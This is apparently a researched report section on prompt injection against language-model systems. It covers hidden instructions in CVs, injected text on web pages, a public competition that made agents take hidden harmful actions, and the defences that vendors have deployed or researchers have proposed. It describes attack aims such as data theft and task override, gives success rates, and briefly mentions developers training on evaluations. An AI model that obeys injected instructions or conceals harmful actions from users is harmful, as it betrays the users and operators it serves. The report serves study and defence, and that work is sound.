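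### Hidden text in CVs

Many employers use a language model to screen CVs, which gives job applicants a reason to manipulate it. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ. They looked for text that software would extract but a human reader wouldn't see, then had a language model judge whether someone had hidden it on purpose.

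The researchers found hidden text in 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained only data, such as lists of skills or invented experience. The published shares imply that about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the model. The researchers count both kinds as prompt injection, but hidden keywords already appeared in CVs from 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. They also work on any software that matches keywords.

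According to the abstract, these injections have become noticeably more common in the past one to two years. In the dataset with the longest history, however, the share of affected CVs was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. On one hireEZ product, the estimated number of affected CVs kept growing because the total number of CVs grew.

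Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound. This is doubtful, because they estimate that about 14% of the detector's alarms were false. The detector also misses an unknown number of cases. The researchers checked 100 CVs that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of 3%, three times the rate they reported.

They also tested general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had hidden text:

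- PromptGuard caught five.
- PromptArmor, which asks a language model to look for injections, caught seven.
- DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged nearly all the honest CVs too.

These detectors cannot distinguish a list of skills that the applicant hid from a visible one. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text works much better, and hireEZ now does this in its products. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the 100 test cases were ones the researchers' own detectors had already caught.

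The study doesn't show whether hidden text got anyone an interview. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), controlled experiments by other researchers found that hidden self-promotion improves a candidate's ranking when the candidates are similar and few of them use it, but that the advantage disappears when many do.

### Injections on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The pages came from part of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The researchers reviewed the matches and discarded more than half, many of which were tutorials or articles about prompt injection.

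This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. The search would miss injections in unusual wording and all false data. It also excluded most social media posts. Google, which used the same archive for a similar study, notes that Common Crawl skips sites that require a login.

Khodayari and colleagues found more cases through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the injections were for. One injection can have several purposes.

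| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

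More than three-quarters of the injections came from the sites' own operators. Many seem to be owners trying to keep AI companies' crawlers off their pages, unlike the e-mail thief in Maria's example. These are still prompt injections because they work against the wishes of whoever runs the crawler, but a user who hears that the web contains thousands of injections may imagine something more dangerous.

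The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. The rates were highest for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%, probably because the structure showed that the instruction was in an unusual place, such as a comment in the page's code.

Security companies have found more malicious examples. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported injections on live websites that it had found in data collected by the company's products. They included the first attempt it had observed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by Zscaler, another security company. One used fake software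 documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Such reports establish that criminals are attempting these attacks. However, a company's most striking finds do not show how common the attacks are, and an injection on a page is not evidence that an agent obeyed it.

### A public competition against agents

For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) invited the public to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

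The competition's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2 and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants also broke the 70B Meta-SecAlign model, which was trained to resist such attacks. A set of attacks selected from the competition includes 217 that worked on it.

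These rates fall considerably when the attack must also stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also passed the concealment test.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker might lack, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning. But the rates average over all attempts, including those by beginners and early experiments, so a skilled attacker could succeed much more often. The few attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

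Success rates also varied widely between scenarios. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, despite about 12,000 attempts, but they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An agent's risk may therefore depend heavily on its job. All these models are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better. When the researchers ran the selected attacks again, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

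The competition ran with the filters off, so it can't show what guardrails would have caught. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to build defences into the system's design as well as into the model.

### Rare attacks and high success rates

Observed attacks are far rarer than success rates in tests might suggest. If about eight pages in a million contain an injection and a model obeys at most 8% of them, fewer than one page in a million would affect it. This calculation assumes that agents visit pages at random, which they don't. In the two campaigns Zscaler documented, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results to make agents more likely to find them.

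The attacks people use are also much cruder than those in research papers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the web injections they collected, and Zhang and colleagues found no CV with a computer-optimised injection. This may be partly because unusual attacks are harder to find, but the findings still support the earlier argument that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

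Low attack rates on the open web are less reassuring for an agent that someone has a reason to target, such as a payments agent or a company's e-mail assistant. Such an agent may face very few attacks, but those could come from people who have studied the system and can try again, so the competition is probably a better guide to its risk than the web scans. RealHarm suggests that false answers are a more common problem than attacks for a public chatbot with no access to private data.

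## Why do deployed defences differ from proposed ones?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish some information about how they defend their products against prompt injection. Their measures fall into the same broad classes as the defences in published research, but few specific designs from papers have reached products. Of the system designs, Microsoft's FIDES has come closest to reaching a product, as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework.

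### What companies have put into use

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a layered defence for Gemini, with protection at each stage of handling a prompt. SC Media's *Google bolsters Gemini's defenses against prompt injection intrusions* names the layers. For Maria's e-mail summary, they would work roughly like this:

1. A classifier checks the incoming e-mails for injected instructions.
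2. Extra text in the model's input reminds it to keep to Maria's task.
3. The application asks Maria to confirm certain actions before it carries them out.
4. The application removes suspicious links and risky formatting from the answer, because loading something from an outside address can carry private text to an attacker.
5. If one of these measures has stopped an attack, a notice tells Maria.

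According to daily.dev's *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google also uses fixed rules about which tools an agent may combine, and trains Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions. When Google learns of a new attack, it generates variations to retrain its classifiers. A tool called Simula increased the amount of this training data by 75%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the classifiers stop. Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. Google writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

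OpenAI instead offers a setting, Lockdown Mode, that removes features. The company announced it for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode disables deep research, agent mode, file downloads and images from the web. ChatGPT can still browse, but only saved copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network for an attacker to read. None of these restrictions depends on the model recognising an attack. Lockdown Mode resembles the design that Dongol proved secure against leaks, in which an agent loses its sending tool before it reads anything untrusted.

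In *OpenAI Help*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thought the design of Lockdown Mode looked "really good". He relates it to what he calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Lockdown Mode mostly removes the third.

Lockdown Mode leaves several gaps, which OpenAI's help page of the same name describes. An injection in an uploaded file or a saved page can still make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't affect network access in the coding agent Codex or change ChatGPT's memory. Users can also switch it off for a single chat, so an injection stored in memory might still do harm in that chat. In a company's workspace, connected apps stay on unless an administrator restricts them. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps, or any action whose effects an attacker might be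 able to see.

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the network, such as internet access in Codex. Users decide whether to use these features, and OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once protection has improved enough.

Companies say less about measures against copying. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag distillation attempts as well as requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the security of model weights among the controls on models the company uses internally.

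### What the reported success rates mean

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card, and Digital Applied (2026) reports those for two later models.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Production safeguards | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8 |
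| The same | 200 | Off | 78.6 |
| The same | 200 | On | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 2.09 |
| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 0.41 |

The same model was safe in one setting and easy to attack in another. Each attempt on the computer-using agent had a 17.8% chance of success. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have had a 98% chance of succeeding within 20. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been far harder to break than others. The safeguards cut that rate by about a quarter, which still left the attacker with more than a 50% chance of success.

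The significance of the 0.41% figure depends on what it measures. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked, an attacker would succeed in about one scenario in 244. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Anthropic may also have used stronger attacks in the later coding tests, so the coding figures don't show that Opus 4.6 was more secure than its successors.

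The companies' summaries for more recent models mostly compare them with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), however, explains that resistance improved for web pages and tools but declined for text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 had the best result then seen on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls that model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company choosing a model for an e-mail agent can't tell from such statements how often an attack would succeed.

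### Proposed and deployed defences side by side

| Class of defence | What research proposes | Tested adaptively? | Known to be in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Trained classifiers, known-answer checks, probes | Yes. Attacks beat four general filters 71% of the time or more; Anthropic's filter for weapons questions did much better | Google's injection classifiers; Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters for dangerous subjects |
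| Trained resistance | StruQ, SecAlign, DefensiveTokens, SecPO | Yes. Attacks beat earlier methods almost every time; SecPO kept them to 9–13% in its developers' main tests | Google's and OpenAI's training against injection |
| System design | Information-flow control, CaMeL, rules for each task | Partly. Information-flow control stopped every adaptive memory attack; most other tests used fixed attacks | OpenAI's Lockdown Mode; Google's tool rules; FIDES, as an experimental feature |
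| Retraining lock | TAR; feature locks such as Locket | Yes, for TAR, which failed under tampering | None known in a major product; OpenAI checks models that customers fine-tune |
| Weight protection | Enclaves, disguised weights, fingerprints | Little | Anthropic's two-person approval and limits on outgoing data; classifiers that flag distillation |

Deployed defences differ from proposed ones partly because many of the proposed ones don't work well enough. Developers have little reason to install a retraining lock that an ordinary fine-tuning run might break. In *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues report on a November 2025 seminar of academic and industry researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. In a talk there, Ilia Shumailov of AI Sequrity Company said that "effective and deployable defenses remain limited" despite all the research. Giovanni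 Cherubin of Microsoft argued that each existing approach to prompt injection has inherent limitations.

### Lost usefulness and false alarms

If strong defences were left out of products because they make them less useful, companies would offer them only to people with unusual needs. OpenAI does this with Lockdown Mode, which it describes as "not necessary for most users" and aims at people such as executives and security teams. FIDES would impose a similar loss of usefulness on everyone, since it completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

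Loss of usefulness is a weaker explanation for why no major provider is known to offer DefensiveTokens, since they hardly affected the quality of answers. A provider might still hesitate because the researchers tested them only on single instructions, and similar tests of SecAlign had not revealed its failure on agent tasks.

False alarms haven't stopped companies from using filters. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards to catch too much so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of traffic, and the Fable 5 safeguards cover more subjects. The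 Fable 5 figure also includes correct triggers.

Anthropic reduced the harm from each false alarm by passing flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them as many filters would. The safeguards still lowered performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, and the blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, the cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The fallback also has a security drawback, because every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the weaker model.

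Companies seem willing to accept many false alarms when they fear a catastrophe. Anthropic, for example, temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 while it works to lower the false-alarm rate. An injection filter is harder to justify this way because it has no short list of forbidden subjects and would have to inspect nearly everything an agent reads.

### Cost, delay and access to the model

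Computing cost doesn't seem to be decisive for the largest developers. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model itself and isn't an injection defence, but it shows that a company will pay for an extra check on every agent if it considers the risk serious. Cost is a better explanation for particular designs, such as the version of FIDES for computer-using agents, which uses many tokens. Cost also matters more to a small firm that pays for every token.

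There is less evidence about how delay affects which defences companies deploy. Disabling a feature or applying a fixed rule adds almost no delay, so delay can't explain why companies don't use these defences more. Google's confirmation requests do slow an agent down, but they take up the user's time rather than Google's.

Limited access to the model explains much of what application builders do. A firm that builds on a closed model can't retrain it with SecPO, add DefensiveTokens or attach a probe to its internal activations. It can restrict tools and check outputs, because these require control only of the surrounding software. Access explains little about the choices of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have full access to their own models. They must either have other reasons for not adopting a published training method or use something similar without saying so.

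### Who is responsible for which part

Companies that build on a model through its API don't necessarily get all the protection in the developer's own chatbot. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai, than through the API with no system prompt. The instructions also helped a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1. A company whose system prompt covers only its opening hours may not realise that it lacks such instructions.

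Responsibility for the pasted-text weakness in Opus 5.5 is also split. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the behaviours that builders can address through prompts and surrounding software. This is reasonable, since only the application can record that a user pasted something. But a builder who relies on the model's good results for web pages might do nothing about the weakness. A model developer also can't supply everything a filter needs, such as the shop prices that would expose an invented discount like those in RealHarm.

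Unclear responsibility fits the evidence better than cost does. It can explain why an application lacks a defence that exists and that somebody could afford. In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode adds a third party, the administrator, because the protection depends on how they set up the apps.

### Research on models that companies have replaced

Researchers tested FIDES on GPT-4o and SecAlign on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a company with a much newer model can't assume the results still apply. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered this a general problem. Günnemann and colleagues report that replacing a model with its successor is usually trivial, and that the successor may resist the old attacks with no added defence. The group also says companies have an incentive to "train on the evals", so the successor may have been trained on the test itself, which would make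 an unsolved problem look solved.

Success rates measured on older models may not apply to newer ones, but newer models may still need the defences. The recent Qwen3.6-27B was easy to attack until SecPO was added, and Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable when it operated a computer. System designs should also stay effective for longer than filters or training, because a rule that blocks an outgoing e-mail works the same way whichever model tries to send it.

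Choosing a defence is also difficult because, as the Dagstuhl group noted, a good adaptive attack is specific to one defence and one test environment, so researchers can't easily use it to compare two defences. The group also found that many examples in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together, so a test with hundreds of cases may provide much less evidence than its size suggests. It recommended shared testing software that would work with any attack or defence, with content that changes so that developers can't train on it.

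The seminar listed the practical trade-offs of deployment among its open questions, but none of its six working groups took up that subject.

### Deployed measures without outside tests

Some deployed defences also seem to lack published evaluations. OpenAI's announcement and help page for Lockdown Mode describe what it blocks but include no test results, and no outside evaluation seems to have appeared. The same is true of OpenAI's monitoring of tool use and of Google's layers of defence in combination.

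A setting that cuts off network requests needs less testing than a classifier because its logic is easy to follow. But it blocks only the routes its designers thought of. OpenAI says data could still get out through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. Outside testers would be well placed to look for these routes.

Even extensive public tests often leave out the deployed safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their filters for the competition against agents, and Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. This is a sensible way to measure the model alone, but the success rate of attacks against the whole product is more useful to customers. For Opus 4.6, that rate was 57.1%, compared with 78.6% for the model alone.

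### Secrecy and disclosure

The LLMSEC workshop's organisers write in their introduction to the proceedings, published by ACL, that industry "sees and deflects advanced attacks rapidly without sharing details", while academics discover new classes of attack and analyse them in depth. They say this departs from traditional language research but is common in security.

Companies have good reason to keep some details private. An attacker who knows a filter's threshold or the phrases it detects can prepare for it, and publishing an attack before fixing the flaw puts customers at risk. But secrecy is a poor substitute for sound design, and it helped MELON only a little in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

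Secrecy can also affect honest users. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier AI without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the plan, which involved rewriting prompts and using steering vectors (numbers added inside a model to change its behaviour). A user who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had intervened. After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, and users now see when a classifier moves them to the weaker model. These safeguards concerned misuse, but a hidden injection filter that removed part of an e-mail would create the same uncertainty.

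Disclosure would help builders most where responsibility is split, because they need to know which inputs the developer has protected and which they must protect themselves. It would also let researchers test the defences people actually use. One Dagstuhl group proposed a certificate for AI systems that might cover, for example, "prompt injection protection". An assessor would define the system's tasks and possible harms, measure how likely users are to encounter those harms, and update the certificate as attacks change. In another talk at the seminar, Kathrin Grosse of IBM suggested reporting AI security incidents, which could reveal some of the attacks that companies now deflect in private.

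The case for secrecy is strongest for unpatched flaws and filter settings, as well as for test questions, which lose their value once a developer trains on them. It is much weaker for results such as Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, which are broken down by setting and number of attempts and show the effect of safeguards. An attacker learns little from these figures about how the safeguards work.
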